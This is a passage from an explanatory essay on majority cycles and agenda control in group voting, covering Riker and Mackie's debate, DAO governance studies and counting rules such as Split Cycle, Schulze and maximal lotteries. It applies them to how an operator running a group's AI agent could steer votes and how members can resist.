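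Cycles in large elections can also depend on very few votes. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had done the reverse, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Nobody could have used opinion polls to plan an agenda around a margin that small, but an operator that already held every member's ranking could calculate the margin exactly.

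Even when there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate can lose. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich would have beaten both other candidates head to head, but the runoff count eliminated him first because he had the fewest first-choice votes. The choice of counting rule seems to matter less when voters largely agree on what they are judging. In Barbaro and Kurella's elections, the Borda count chose the Condorcet winner about 93% of the time. In the city rankings, plurality voting chose the Condorcet winner in only 46% of the samples that had one.

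### Riker's cycles and Mackie's replies

Before such data existed, the argument was mostly about famous votes in the US Congress. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker described several as majority cycles that politicians had manipulated. Mackie disputes these accounts in *Democracy Defended* and argues that they helped make the view of democracy as "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible" the main intellectual trend in American political science.

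One of Riker's examples is the Wilmot Proviso. In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for money, in effect to start acquiring the northern half of Mexico. Northern Democrats in the House proposed the proviso, an amendment to ban slavery in the new territory. Riker saw a cycle among three options: no money, money without the ban, and money with it. Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, replies that Riker misread a vote in the Congressional record, and that the correct reading shows no cycle. He attributes the request's initial failure to "mischiefs and blunders".

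The other famous case is a bill of 1956 to give federal aid for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed denying the money to segregated schools. The House adopted Powell's amendment and then rejected the amended bill. In simplified form, Riker's explanation requires three groups, any two of which make a majority:

| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
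| Supporters of Powell's amendment | Aid with the condition | Aid without it | No aid |
| Southern Democrats | Aid without the condition | No aid | Aid with it |
| Opponents of federal aid | No aid | Aid with the condition | Aid without it |

The recorded votes don't establish that there was a cycle in which aid with the condition beats aid without it, aid without it beats no aid, and no aid beats aid with the condition. The opponents of aid may have backed the amendment only to defeat the bill. If they preferred aid without the condition to aid with it, then aid without the condition was the Condorcet winner, and they defeated it by voting strategically. It is also uncertain whether the bill had a majority without the amendment, because the House never took a final vote on that version. Mackie denies that there was a cycle here too.

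Political scientists use the term "killer amendment" for an amendment whose adoption causes a bill to fail. Later researchers, including John Wilkerson in 1999 and Charles Finocchiaro and Jeffery Jenkins in 2008, searched for others in Congress and found that successful ones are rare. This counts against Riker's picture of constant manipulation, but less clearly against cycles. If a bill's supporters look ahead, they will vote down a killer amendment even if they like what it says, so a cycle could exist without a defeated bill to reveal it. Powell's supporters would have had to vote against their own cause to save the school bill, which is hard to explain to constituents. Members of an online group who vote in private might find such a vote easier.

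Congress's voting record as a whole also looks orderly. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used two centuries of recorded votes to place members of Congress on a scale that runs roughly from left to right. A member's position predicts more than 80% of individual votes, and adding a second scale improves this by only a few percentage points. If members' preferences were single-peaked on one such scale, there would be no majority cycles.

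The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing that every member votes with the winning side would already be right well over half the time. Party leaders also decide most of what comes to a vote, and they may prefer questions that unite their own party against the other. Votes on those questions would fit a single scale even if members disagreed in more complicated ways about bills that never reached the floor.

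In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie argues more generally that real people's rankings are at least mildly correlated, so reasonable voting rules tend to select the same option. Barbaro and Kurella's results support him on elections, but the online polls and city rankings suggest the correlation can be much weaker elsewhere.

### Committees without an equilibrium

In laboratory experiments, researchers can create a cycle deliberately and observe what a group does. In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott asked five-member committees to choose a point on a two-dimensional grid by majority vote, and paid each member according to the point chosen. In some committees, the payments made one point unbeatable, and members usually settled close to it. In others, whatever point was chosen, a majority would have earned more at some other point. Those committees also settled in a fairly small region,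 although McKelvey's theorem implies that a series of votes could have led them anywhere on the grid.

At the time, nobody had a good explanation for the location of that region. In 2006, William Bianco and colleagues used a computer to estimate the uncovered set for these and similar experiments. In theory, strategic voters should end up in this set, and most of the committees' choices fell inside it.

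These experiments are reassuring about cycles but not about agenda setters. Any member of Fiorina and Plott's committees could make a proposal, so when one member suggested something extreme, another soon countered with something moderate. An operator who alone could make proposals wouldn't face that check. The results also mean that stable outcomes are weaker evidence against cycles, because these committees reached moderate decisions even though every option could lose to another.

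### What happens as options multiply

A model that drafts directives can produce far more options than any party system. Sauermann shows that if three people rank a large number of options at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner is roughly 2.78 divided by the square root of the number of options. That is about 28% for 100 options and 9% for 1,000.

Some patterns of preference make majority cycles more likely than random preferences do. Suppose the neighbours' agent sends a daily report at a fixed hour, and each neighbour wants it as soon as possible after finishing work. Dana finishes at 6 a.m., Eli at 2 p.m. and Farah at 10 p.m. Moving the report an hour earlier shortens the wait for everyone except a neighbour who finishes work at the current hour, who would then have to wait until the next day. At least two of the three therefore always vote to move it an hour earlier, and after 24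 votes the report is back at its original hour. All three rank the hours in the same repeating order but start at different points. Sauermann proves that when people's starting points are drawn at random, this pattern gives the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner. For three people and 100 options, that chance is about 3%.

Most choices don't produce majority cycles. Sauermann gives the example of a group of friends looking for a holiday rental, and notes that such groups usually find one because some rentals are better than others.

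Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, extend the mathematics to options that differ in popularity. They study people ranking a language model's possible responses to a prompt. With at least three people and *n* responses, they prove that

probability of a majority cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, a cycle therefore becomes almost certain, and the remaining doubt shrinks exponentially.

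The result depends on a model in which each person in effect ranks the responses by raffle. Every response has some number of tickets, and the first one drawn takes first place. The person removes that response, draws again for second place, and continues until all the responses are ranked. A given response has the same number of tickets in everyone's raffle, but each person draws independently. The ticket counts must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum however many responses there are.

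This is demanding in two ways. First, it leaves out factions and similarities between options. In the raffle, a person who ranks one cost-cutting directive highly is no more likely to rank another one highly. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, voters favoured parties close to their own position, and patterns of this kind prevented cycles.

Second, a good option can have only a limited advantage, which matters most in small groups. Suppose one directive has ten tickets and each of 1,000 others has one. Each member has a 10 in 11 chance of preferring the popular directive to any given rival. With three members, the popular directive still loses the majority vote to about 23 of the 1,000 rivals on average. With 33 members, the chance that it loses to even one is less than one in a million. The theorem still holds for 33 members, but its constants depend on the number of people, and it might take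 an enormous number of options before the theorem mattered.

A cycle somewhere in the list is also less serious than the lack of a Condorcet winner. A group of 33 members would very probably have cycles among the 1,000 unpopular directives, but the popular directive would still beat them all. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero, but much more slowly. This holds even if a minority of voters have preferences that don't follow the raffle.

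### Which votes an agent's resemble

When a group chooses among a few complete proposals that differ mainly in how much the agent should spend or how cautious it should be, its vote resembles an election. There will usually be a Condorcet winner, so an operator will gain little from reordering the options. The operator may still have other ways to influence the result, such as a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which doesn't require a cycle.

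Votes on how to divide a budget or the agent's working time are different, because every division can lose to another if members care only about their own shares. The rarity of cycles among political parties doesn't show that they will be rare in these votes. A sense of fairness might prevent cycles, as it seems to have done in Eavey and Miller's laboratory committees.

Agents can also face questions that no party system has organised. Parties combine positions on tax, schools and defence into a few packages, and voters learn roughly where each party stands. Nobody has done this for a residents' association deciding on roof repairs, message storage and a newsletter. A separate yes-or-no vote on each question can't produce a cycle within that question, but if the operator combines the questions into packages, members may rank the packages in very different ways.

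How often cycles occur also depends on who can add options. Levmore argues in *Public Choice Defended*, a review of Mackie's book, that almost any winning majority will split if its opponents can keep adding alternatives. If most legislators want to give Egypt a billion dollars in aid, an opponent can propose the same grant with a condition attached, then a slightly larger grant, until some of the majority break away.

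The neighbours' surplus shows how easily this can work. In the version of their preferences without a cycle, the reserve fund is the Condorcet winner, so Farah can't get her refund by reordering the votes. She now proposes spending half the surplus on patching the roof and refunding the other half, which sounds like a compromise.

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Roof | Half and half | Reserve | Refund |
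| Eli | Reserve | Refund | Half and half | Roof |
| Farah | Refund | Half and half | Reserve | Roof |

Nobody has changed their mind about the original options, and the reserve fund still beats the refund. But Dana and Farah vote for the compromise over the reserve fund, and Eli and Farah vote for the refund over the compromise. If the others vote sincerely, Farah can get her refund by putting the compromise against the reserve fund first, then the refund against the winner.

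Mackie argues that in such cases a cycle among nearly identical options does little harm. That is fair if the sums differ by a few euros. Levmore replies that small differences can matter a great deal to some people. The neighbours' compromise also led them from saving the whole surplus to paying it all out. An operator whose model can draft hundreds of variations would find one that splits a majority more easily than Farah did.

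### Cycles that leave no trace

Agenda control can also keep a cycle out of the record. When Farah ordered the votes in the neighbours' original cycle, the record showed only that the roof beat the reserve fund and the refund beat the roof. Those results look like a consistent group ranking with the refund on top. Only a vote between the reserve fund and the refund would have revealed the cycle, and Farah's agenda didn't include one. With ten options, an agenda of this kind puts only nine of the 45 possible pairs to a vote.

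Gatekeeping has a similar effect. If an operator keeps one option in a three-way cycle off the ballot, the vote between the other two produces an ordinary majority decision. If members vote strategically, the record may not show their real preferences even between the options they voted on. Years of consistent results therefore don't establish that members' preferences were free of cycles.

That is why the election surveys and online polls are better evidence than the history of Congress. People rated or ranked every option on the list, so researchers could compare pairs that no legislature would have put to a vote. But these data still cover only the options that somebody chose to list.

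Training on human feedback can also hide a cycle, because it often reduces everyone's preferences to a single score for each response. Liu and colleagues prove that such scores can reproduce the majority's preferences only if there is no cycle, because no set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If the neighbours' agent scored the roof, the reserve fund and the refund this way, it would still rank them first, second and third. Two of the three neighbours would prefer another option to the one ranked first, but they couldn't see this from the scores.

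## Countermeasures that change who may propose and when

An operator has a lot of control if it makes every proposal, can adapt each one to the last result and knows when the voting will end. A group can reduce that control by changing who may propose, what a proposal may contain, how many votes a proposal needs or when the voting ends.

### More proposals than members can read

The simplest change is to let every member propose directives. If Dana, Eli and Farah can all do so, the operator can no longer keep the full refund off the ballot or make them choose between its proposal and a bad default. But any member with a language model could then submit a thousand directives in an afternoon.

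Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, studied how voting in 136 DAOs varied with the number of proposals between 2020 and 2022. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, the number of people who voted at least once grew roughly in proportion to the number of proposals. Beyond that, 10% more proposals went with only about 6% more voters. More proposals also went with less concentrated voting power up to about 17 a quarter, and with more concentrated voting power beyond that. The turning points are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from about two proposals to 34), and quarters with many proposals may also have disputes that change who votes.

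Some DAOs already far exceed these numbers. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports averages of 42 to 55 proposals a month in the three busiest DAOs it covers on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, and warns that spam or inexpert proposals could reduce engagement. Neither study measured the effect of machine-written proposals, which would take even less effort to produce.

A group that can't vote on every proposal could draw a member by lot and let that member make one. This is safer than drawing from proposals already submitted, because if the three neighbours submit one each and the operator submits 997, the draw will pick one of the operator's 99.7% of the time. Drawing members works only if nobody can register as several members. A deposit for each proposal would also discourage flooding, though it would deter poorer members more than a company.

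### Amending a proposal before the vote

In 1989, the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn compared two rules for dividing money among the members of a group. Under a closed rule, a randomly drawn member proposes a division and everyone votes on it immediately. If it fails, the group draws another proposer. Under an open rule, a second randomly drawn member can either send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment, in which case members vote between the amendment and the original.

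Suppose five members divide $25, and every extra round shrinks the money by a fifth. Under the closed rule, rejecting the first proposal leaves $20. Each member has the same chance of proposing next, so each expects $4 on average. The first proposer can therefore buy two votes for $4 each, keep $17 and give the other two members nothing.

Under the open rule, the proposer must also consider who will be drawn next, because a member who gets nothing will offer an amendment. Satisfying a member who could amend costs about $6, which is more than buying a vote. The proposer does best by offering $6 to each of two members and keeping $13, which leaves an even chance that the next member drawn will offer an amendment.

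Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer tested these predictions with groups of five students in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (2002; journal version 2003).

| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-largest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Proposals passed in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

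The observed shares are averages for divisions that passed. The open rule reduced the proposer's advantage, as the theory predicts, and protected the members who would otherwise have been left out. In the last five votes of each session, 65% of closed-rule proposals gave the two worst-off members $2 or less between them, compared with 4% of open-rule proposals.

Proposers got much less than predicted because students rejected every first-round share below $4 and usually accepted $5, an equal share. But proposers learned to ask for more. In a second, 25-vote experiment under the closed rule, which included a participant told to make increasingly greedy proposals, the average proposer was asking for $12.05 by the end. A few fair results in a group's first months would therefore be weak evidence that its proposers will stay modest.

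The open rule delays decisions, probably more in large groups than Baron and Ferejohn thought. Britz and Gersbach (2026) point out in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* that members may vote for a proposal they would have amended given the chance. A proposer can therefore win a majority while satisfying only a few of the members who might otherwise amend the proposal. In a group of 51 patient members, the proposer keeps 27% and satisfies only seven others. The next member drawn has a 14% chance of being one of the seven, so the group goes through about six amendments on average before it votes. Under the closed rule, the proposer would keep 51% and the group would vote immediately.

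If each delay halves the value of what such a group is dividing, every member can expect less under the open rule, even before anyone knows who will propose first. Britz and Gersbach suggest that a small, representative committee could amend the proposal before the full group votes yes or no. An operator that chose the committee could recover much of its control. An operator that liked the default could also use a model to write endless amendments, unless only members drawn by lot could amend.

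### Keeping the next proposer secret

Choosing proposers at random spreads power only if nobody knows who will be next. Suppose Dana proposes how to divide 100 hours of the agent's time, two of the three neighbours must agree, and the published schedule names Eli as the next proposer. If everyone expects Eli to take all 100 hours, Farah gains nothing by waiting for his turn. In theory, Dana can then offer Farah nothing and still get her vote.

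Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) prove in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* that the first proposer takes everything if a proposal needs *q* votes and members can always rule out at least *q* people as the next proposer. An open rule then helps little, because the proposer has to share only with the first person who could amend. A published calendar of proposers, normally a sign of good administration, can therefore concentrate power. A group can avoid this by drawing each proposer only after the previous vote has closed.

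Random proposers can work especially well for questions on a single scale. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) study a fixed number of rounds in which each proposal faces the winner of the previous round. Suppose the members of a large association have preferred monthly spending limits spread evenly between €0 and €100, the default is €20, and there are two rounds. If the first proposer wants €30 and gets it passed, the second proposer can raise the limit to as much as €70. The result will be €50 on average, but it might be €70. If she instead proposes €50, no later proposal can beat it, because it is the Condorcet winner. A risk-averse proposer will therefore choose €50 out of self-interest.

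If members' favourites are less evenly spread, someone with an extreme favourite may take the risk of proposing it. Even then, under Gersbach and Valkanova's conditions, the chance of reaching the Condorcet winner within six rounds is more than 96.8%. The conditions include a publicly known distribution of favourites, so many members that no single vote matters, and payoffs that depend only on the final result. Gersbach and Valkanova mention DAOs as a possible use, but they haven't proved the result for small groups or for questions with several scales.

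An operator can't flood the process with proposals here, because each person drawn makes only one. Lack of time is a bigger problem, because a member who unexpectedly gets a request for a proposal may ask the operator's model to write it. The model's draft then sets the agenda in that member's name.

### Propose or vote

Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, offers a way to choose the proposer without a lottery. It makes members give up their vote if they want to propose:

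1. Each member decides whether to propose or to vote.
2. Each member who chose to propose makes one proposal.
3. If there is only one proposal, it passes automatically. If there are more, a random draw selects two, and the members who kept their votes choose between them.

If nobody proposes, a random draw picks one member's favourite. If everybody proposes, nobody is left to vote, so chance decides among the proposals.

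Dana, Eli and Farah want their agent to be able to spend €100, €300 and €800 a month, respectively, without asking. Under this procedure, Eli proposes €300, the others keep their votes, and the proposal passes. Farah would gain nothing by also proposing €800, because Dana would be the only remaining voter and would choose €300. If Farah were the only proposer, Eli could get a better result by proposing too.

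Gersbach proves that this pattern, in which only the median member proposes, is an equilibrium for any odd number of members. The group therefore gets the Condorcet winner after at most one vote. The proof assumes that the options lie on a single scale, that each member's preferences are single-peaked and symmetric around their favourite, and that members know each other's favourites, so Eli knows that he is in the middle.

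Groups with an even number of members can get worse results. Suppose four members want limits of €10, €20, €80 and €90. In one equilibrium, the two middle members propose their limits and a coin toss selects €20 or €80. In another, the two extreme members propose theirs, the other two split their votes, and the toss selects €10 or €90. The member who wants €10 won't withdraw, because €90 would then be the only proposal and would pass automatically.

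Gersbach's solution adds an artificial voter with a random favourite whenever the number of members is even, and uses a series of knockout votes if there are more than two proposals. The median member's favourite is then the only equilibrium result, provided that indifferent members vote. An operator that ran the artificial voter could rig the draw of its favourite, so members would need a way to check the draw.

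Gersbach knows of no real institution that uses this procedure. Losing a vote would discourage members from proposing carelessly, but an operator has no vote to lose, so the rules would have to bar it from proposing. The automatic pass is also risky when people are busy. If Eli misses the announcement and Farah doesn't, the agent's limit becomes €800 without a vote.

### The right to force a vote

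Colorado's GAVEL amendment and the discharge petition in Congress both limit gatekeeping by letting legislators get a vote their leaders don't want. A group with an AI agent could promise a vote, by a fixed date, on any directive that enough members sign, in the sponsors' own words. If the operator could still schedule its own proposal afterwards, it would keep the advantage of proposing last.

The required number of signatures determines whether members can use the right. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average participation rate of about 6.3% in DAOs. At that rate, a petition requiring signatures from 10% of members would need more people than usually vote. Token thresholds create a different barrier. Falk and colleagues note that four large DAOs, including Aave, require a minimum number of tokens for a formal proposal, so small holders may need a large holder to sponsor them.

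Forcing a vote also achieves little if the people who control the agenda have enough votes to win. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.5% of them, insiders such as project owners, administrators and developers had enough voting power on average to decide alone.

Requiring signatures is a good defence against machine-written proposals because a model that can write a thousand directives can't easily find people to support them. The defence fails if members' software signs for them, which could happen on a platform where AI agents take part in deliberations automatically.

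### One issue at a time

An operator that can combine issues can pass things that members would reject separately, or block things they want. Suppose a building's agent may buy three items, and its five members have these views:

| Member | Bike rack | Noticeboard | Garden lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

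Each item has the support of three members. But if the operator puts all three items in one package, members 1, 2 and 3 each dislike most of it and vote it down.

Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, measured how often a hostile agenda setter could defeat the majority by bundling issues. They used American survey answers on 11 political issues to simulate 1,000 committees of 31 people. In every committee, the issues could be divided into packages so that most of them, usually seven or eight of the 11, were decided against the majority. Random packages generally did not have this effect. The agenda setter had to know everyone's views, and the simulated voters voted sincerely and cared equally about every issue.

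Separate votes remove this form of control. In 1972, the political scientist Gerald Kramer showed that if members' views on each issue don't depend on the other issues, even strategic voters will choose the median position on each. Shepsle's 1979 theory of legislatures uses the same idea. If the rules let members change only one issue at a time, a stable result can exist even though some combined proposal would beat it.

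If the neighbours hold separate votes on their agent's monthly hours for the building and for correspondence, they choose 50 and 10, and the operator can't lead them from there to 125 billable hours. But they also can't reach the plan of 60 and 20, which Eli and Farah both prefer. Eli wants more hours on the building and Farah wants more on correspondence, and each would accept the other's increase to get their own. Separate votes prevent that trade, so each increase fails by two votes to one.

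A majority can also dislike the overall result of separate votes. The five members would buy all three items, although members 1, 2 and 3 each oppose two of the purchases. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) discusses this problem, called Anscombe's paradox after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result showing that it can't occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes across the issues.

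*The Price of Majority Support* (2022) suggests choosing, from the combinations a majority supports, the one closest to the results of the separate votes. Here, the agent would drop one item, and four of the five members would agree with at least two of the three decisions. Dropping any of the three items would work, so someone still has to choose which.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one issue. The neighbours had to vote separately on their newsletter's frequency and its editor, and the results contradicted each other. Splitting proposals adds votes, which would make a flood of machine-written directives even harder to follow.

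### Requiring more than a majority

In 1979, the economist Joseph Greenberg worked out how large a majority a group must require to guarantee that some option survives every challenge. If options vary on *d* scales and members prefer a compromise between two options to the worse of them, the group must require more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the votes. That means more than two thirds for two scales, three quarters for three and ten elevenths for ten. Exactly two thirds is not enough for two scales, because two of the three neighbours can always agree to change the plan for their agent's hours.

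Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that requiring a 64% majority guarantees an option no rival can beat, for any number of scales, if members judge options by distance and opinion is spread smoothly around a centre, without separate camps. The average of the members' favourites is such an option. Any straight cut through it leaves less than 64% of the members on either side, so no rival can win 64% of the votes against it. The result doesn't apply to a group with two hostile factions or to one as small as three neighbours.

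A higher requirement makes defaults harder to change, including bad ones. The table again uses the example of the association whose members' preferred limits are spread evenly between €0 and €100. The last column assumes that only the operator can make proposals and that it wants a limit of €100.

| Votes needed | Defaults that no proposal can replace | Highest limit the operator can pass if the default is €0 |
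|---|---|---|
| Just over half | €50 | €100 |
| Two thirds | €33 to €67 | €67 |
| Three quarters | €25 to €75 | €50 |
| Nine tenths | €10 to €90 | €20 |

The requirement therefore weakens an operator that needs members to approve a change, but helps one that already prefers the default. If the operator writes the standing instructions, it could set the limit at €85, and under a nine-tenths rule the members could not lower it.

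Supermajorities also fail to protect members when an adaptable operator can divide something up and hold enough votes. Greenberg's formula suggests that only unanimity would be a high enough requirement for dividing hours among 100 members and an operator, because the division involves 100 separate amounts.

Low turnout makes it hard to choose whether a required percentage should apply to all members or only to the votes cast. If a directive needs approval from two thirds of all members and 6% vote, nothing passes. If it needs two thirds of the votes cast, an operator can flood the ballot with proposals and wait for one to attract little attention.

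### Voting without a deadline

In the earlier example, three users started with 30, 30 and 40 hours of an agent's time, and an operator that could call three votes took all 100 hours. Suppose instead that voting continues until the operator can't or won't change the division again.

The operator can still take user 3's 40 hours if users 1 and 2, who keep 30 each, don't object. Suppose it next proposes to take user 1's hours and give one each to users 2 and 3. User 2 would have 31 hours at first, but users 1 and 3 would have so few that the operator could win their votes by offering them very little, and then take user 2's hours. User 2 therefore votes no, which protects user 1 and keeps the operator at 40 hours. If everyone knew that this vote was the last, user 2 would accept the extra hour and user 1 would lose everything.

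Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong developed this argument in 2011. In their model, one person makes every proposal but can't promise to leave an agreement alone, so members have a reason to defend each other's shares. Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied committees that keep amending the default until nobody can change it or wants to. They found that a member who never proposes can sometimes get everything. Controlling proposals is therefore less valuable without a deadline, but the result may depend on what members expect each other to do.

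Open-ended voting suits standing instructions, such as a spending limit, the agent's tone in letters or how long it stores messages, because members can easily correct them later. It doesn't suit a roofing contract, a tax return or a public statement, which the agent can't undo once it has acted. Voting on these effectively ends when the agent acts, so an operator that controls the timing also controls which vote is the last.

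A group could require the agent to wait until a week has passed without a successful new proposal. If unsuccessful proposals also restarted the week, an operator could delay a decision indefinitely by submitting one every day. Even if only successful proposals restarted it, users 1 and 2 would have to keep voting against each new division. If both missed the same vote, user 3 could pass the operator's proposal alone.

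## Countermeasures that change the ballot and the count

If members rank all the options on one ballot, nobody can gain by choosing the order of the votes. Software can use the rankings to calculate the result of every head-to-head vote, and an option that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) wins. But the group still needs a rule for majority cycles, and someone still writes the list of options.

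### Counting the votes in a cycle

Suppose a building with 12 members has the same three options for its surplus as Dana, Eli and Farah.

| Members | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Roof | Reserve | Refund |
| Five | Reserve | Refund | Roof |
| Four | Refund | Roof | Reserve |

The roof beats the reserve fund by seven votes to five, a margin of 2. The reserve fund beats the refund by a margin of 4, and the refund beats the roof by a margin of 6. These results form a majority cycle.

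*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes discarding the narrowest result in each cycle, which here is the roof's win over the reserve fund. Nothing else beats the reserve fund, so it wins.

The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997, compares chains of wins, each as strong as its smallest margin. The reserve fund beats the refund by 4 and the refund beats the roof by 6, so the chain from the reserve fund to the roof has a strength of 4. The roof directly beats the reserve fund by only 2, so the reserve fund ranks above the roof. It also ranks above the refund, by 4 to 2, and wins.

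With four or more options, Split Cycle and the Schulze method can disagree. Under the Schulze method, an option can lose to one that never beat it head to head. Holliday and Pacuit think the losing side would find this hard to accept, so Split Cycle lets an option eliminate only those it beat directly, which leads to more ties. An operator that decides how to break a tie after seeing the rankings can choose among the tied options, so the group needs to settle the tie-break in advance.

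In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2021), Holliday and Pacuit explain how Split Cycle avoids the conflict in Arrow's theorem. Split Cycle doesn't always produce a full group ranking, and it relaxes the condition that the group's comparison of two options must not depend on other options. Adding an option can cancel one option's win over another but can never reverse it.

The Schulze method has a long record in online groups. Debian, a software project with about 1,000 members, adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018, updated October 2026) counts more than 200 organisations that use the method, with over four million members in total.

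### Near-copies of an option

In the nine-member building, the operator made the reserve fund win the Borda count by adding two slightly worse versions of it. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. Two or more options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A counting rule resists clones if adding or removing one never changes whether an option outside the set of clones wins.

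The Schulze method and Split Cycle both pass this test. In the nine-member building, the refund beats every version of the reserve fund by six votes to three, so it wins no matter how many versions the operator adds.

The definition of a clone is strict, however. Holliday and Pacuit discuss Florida's presidential vote in 2000, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes and Ralph Nader received 97,488. Nader's supporters probably preferred Gore to Bush, but Nader wasn't Gore's clone, because some voters would surely have ranked Bush between them.

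Split Cycle therefore offers a broader guarantee, which the Schulze method lacks. If an option would win without a newcomer, and a majority prefers it to the newcomer, it still wins or ties for first place after the newcomer is added. To unseat a winner, an operator has to add an option that at least ties with it head to head.

Farah's compromise, which spends half the surplus on the roof and refunds the rest, meets that condition because it beats the reserve fund by two votes to one. The compromise creates a cycle in which every margin is one vote. Split Cycle discards all three results, so the reserve fund's certain win becomes a three-way tie.

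Members may also fail to see that clones are useless. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) examines which counting rules make this obvious even to people who reason only a few steps ahead. Ranked Pairs meets this standard. It accepts majority results from the widest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. The Schulze method does not meet it, because it has no natural rounds to follow. A group that wants to discourage clones might prefer a count that members can follow.

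### Letting chance settle a cycle

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no option would beat the lottery on average. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of option *x*, and *m*(*x*, *y*) is the margin by which *x* beats *y* (negative if it loses), then for every option *y*

the sum of *p*(*x*) × *m*(*x*, *y*) over all options *x* must be at least zero.

In a cycle of three options, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

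| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 4 | 4/12, or one third |
| Reserve | 6 | 6/12, or one half |
| Refund | 2 | 2/12, or one sixth |

Half the time the lottery picks the reserve fund, which loses to the roof by 2, and a sixth of the time it picks the refund, which beats the roof by 6. Its average margin against the roof is therefore −1 + 1 = 0. The other two comparisons also come to zero.

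*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) justifies this method partly as a defence against a central planner who splits up the voters or adds similar options. Its first condition is that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group must be able to choose it too. Its second is that if someone adds variants of an option, the variants must share that option's probability in the proportions the group would choose if it voted on the variants alone.

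Suppose the operator replaces the reserve fund with two accounts at different banks, and every member ranks the two accounts next to each other. Together the accounts still have a one-half chance of being chosen, and all of that chance goes to the account that more members prefer. The chances of the roof and the refund don't change.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that, under mild technical assumptions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both conditions. No deterministic rule meets both.

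A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets all the probability, so chance matters only when there isn't one. Brandl and colleagues expect people to accept a lottery more readily for small, repeated decisions than for a major election. A group could also treat the probabilities as shares of a budget. The 12 members would then put half the surplus in reserve, spend a third on the roof and refund a sixth, though a third may not cover the cost of a roof. If they hold a draw instead, they need to be able to check it.

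Researchers have applied both ideas to the training of language models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that standard training on human feedback can violate majority rule, whereas some newer methods that treat training as a game between responses behave like maximal lotteries. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding near-copies of existing responses should barely change the scores a model learns, and shows that the standard method fails this test. Whoever selects the responses that people compare can therefore influence the model's behaviour, much as an operator can influence a vote by padding the ballot.

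### What a better count can't prevent

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that some voter will sometimes do better by submitting an insincere ranking under any counting rule that doesn't use chance, doesn't let one voter dictate the result, and can select any of three or more options.

In the 12-member building, the four members who want the refund like the reserve fund least. If three of them put the roof first, the roof ties with the refund and still beats the reserve fund. The roof then wins under both Split Cycle and the Schulze method, so the four avoid their worst outcome.

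Chance can remove the incentive to vote insincerely. Random dictatorship draws one member at random and adopts that member's favourite option. Brandl and colleagues cite Gibbard's 1977 proof that it is the only rule that is immune to insincere voting and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. But an option supported by only one member in 12 could win even if the other 11 hated it.

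Another limit concerns the list of candidates. In 2001, the economists Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved that under any voting procedure that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship, some candidate can change the result by entering or leaving the election, even without winning.

In the example of the 12 members, the reserve fund wins when all three options are on the ballot. If the operator leaves out the refund, the roof beats the reserve fund by seven votes to five. An operator with a commission on roof repairs can therefore earn it by removing an option that would have lost anyway. Under a maximal lottery, the same omission raises the roof's chance of winning from one third to certainty.

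Holliday and Pacuit defend this kind of effect. Having the refund on the ballot reveals a cycle, which is a reason to give less weight to the roof's narrow win. But if the refund is left off, members' votes can't reveal the cycle.

### When a model writes the options

A model could write a better list than a committee if it looked for options that large groups of members want, including options nobody has proposed. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a process that does this and proved what it guarantees. It produces a short list of statements from people's written opinions, using two kinds of query to a language model:

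- A discriminative query predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query takes a set of people and a number, such as 20, and writes the statement that its 20th-keenest supporter in the set would rate as highly as possible.

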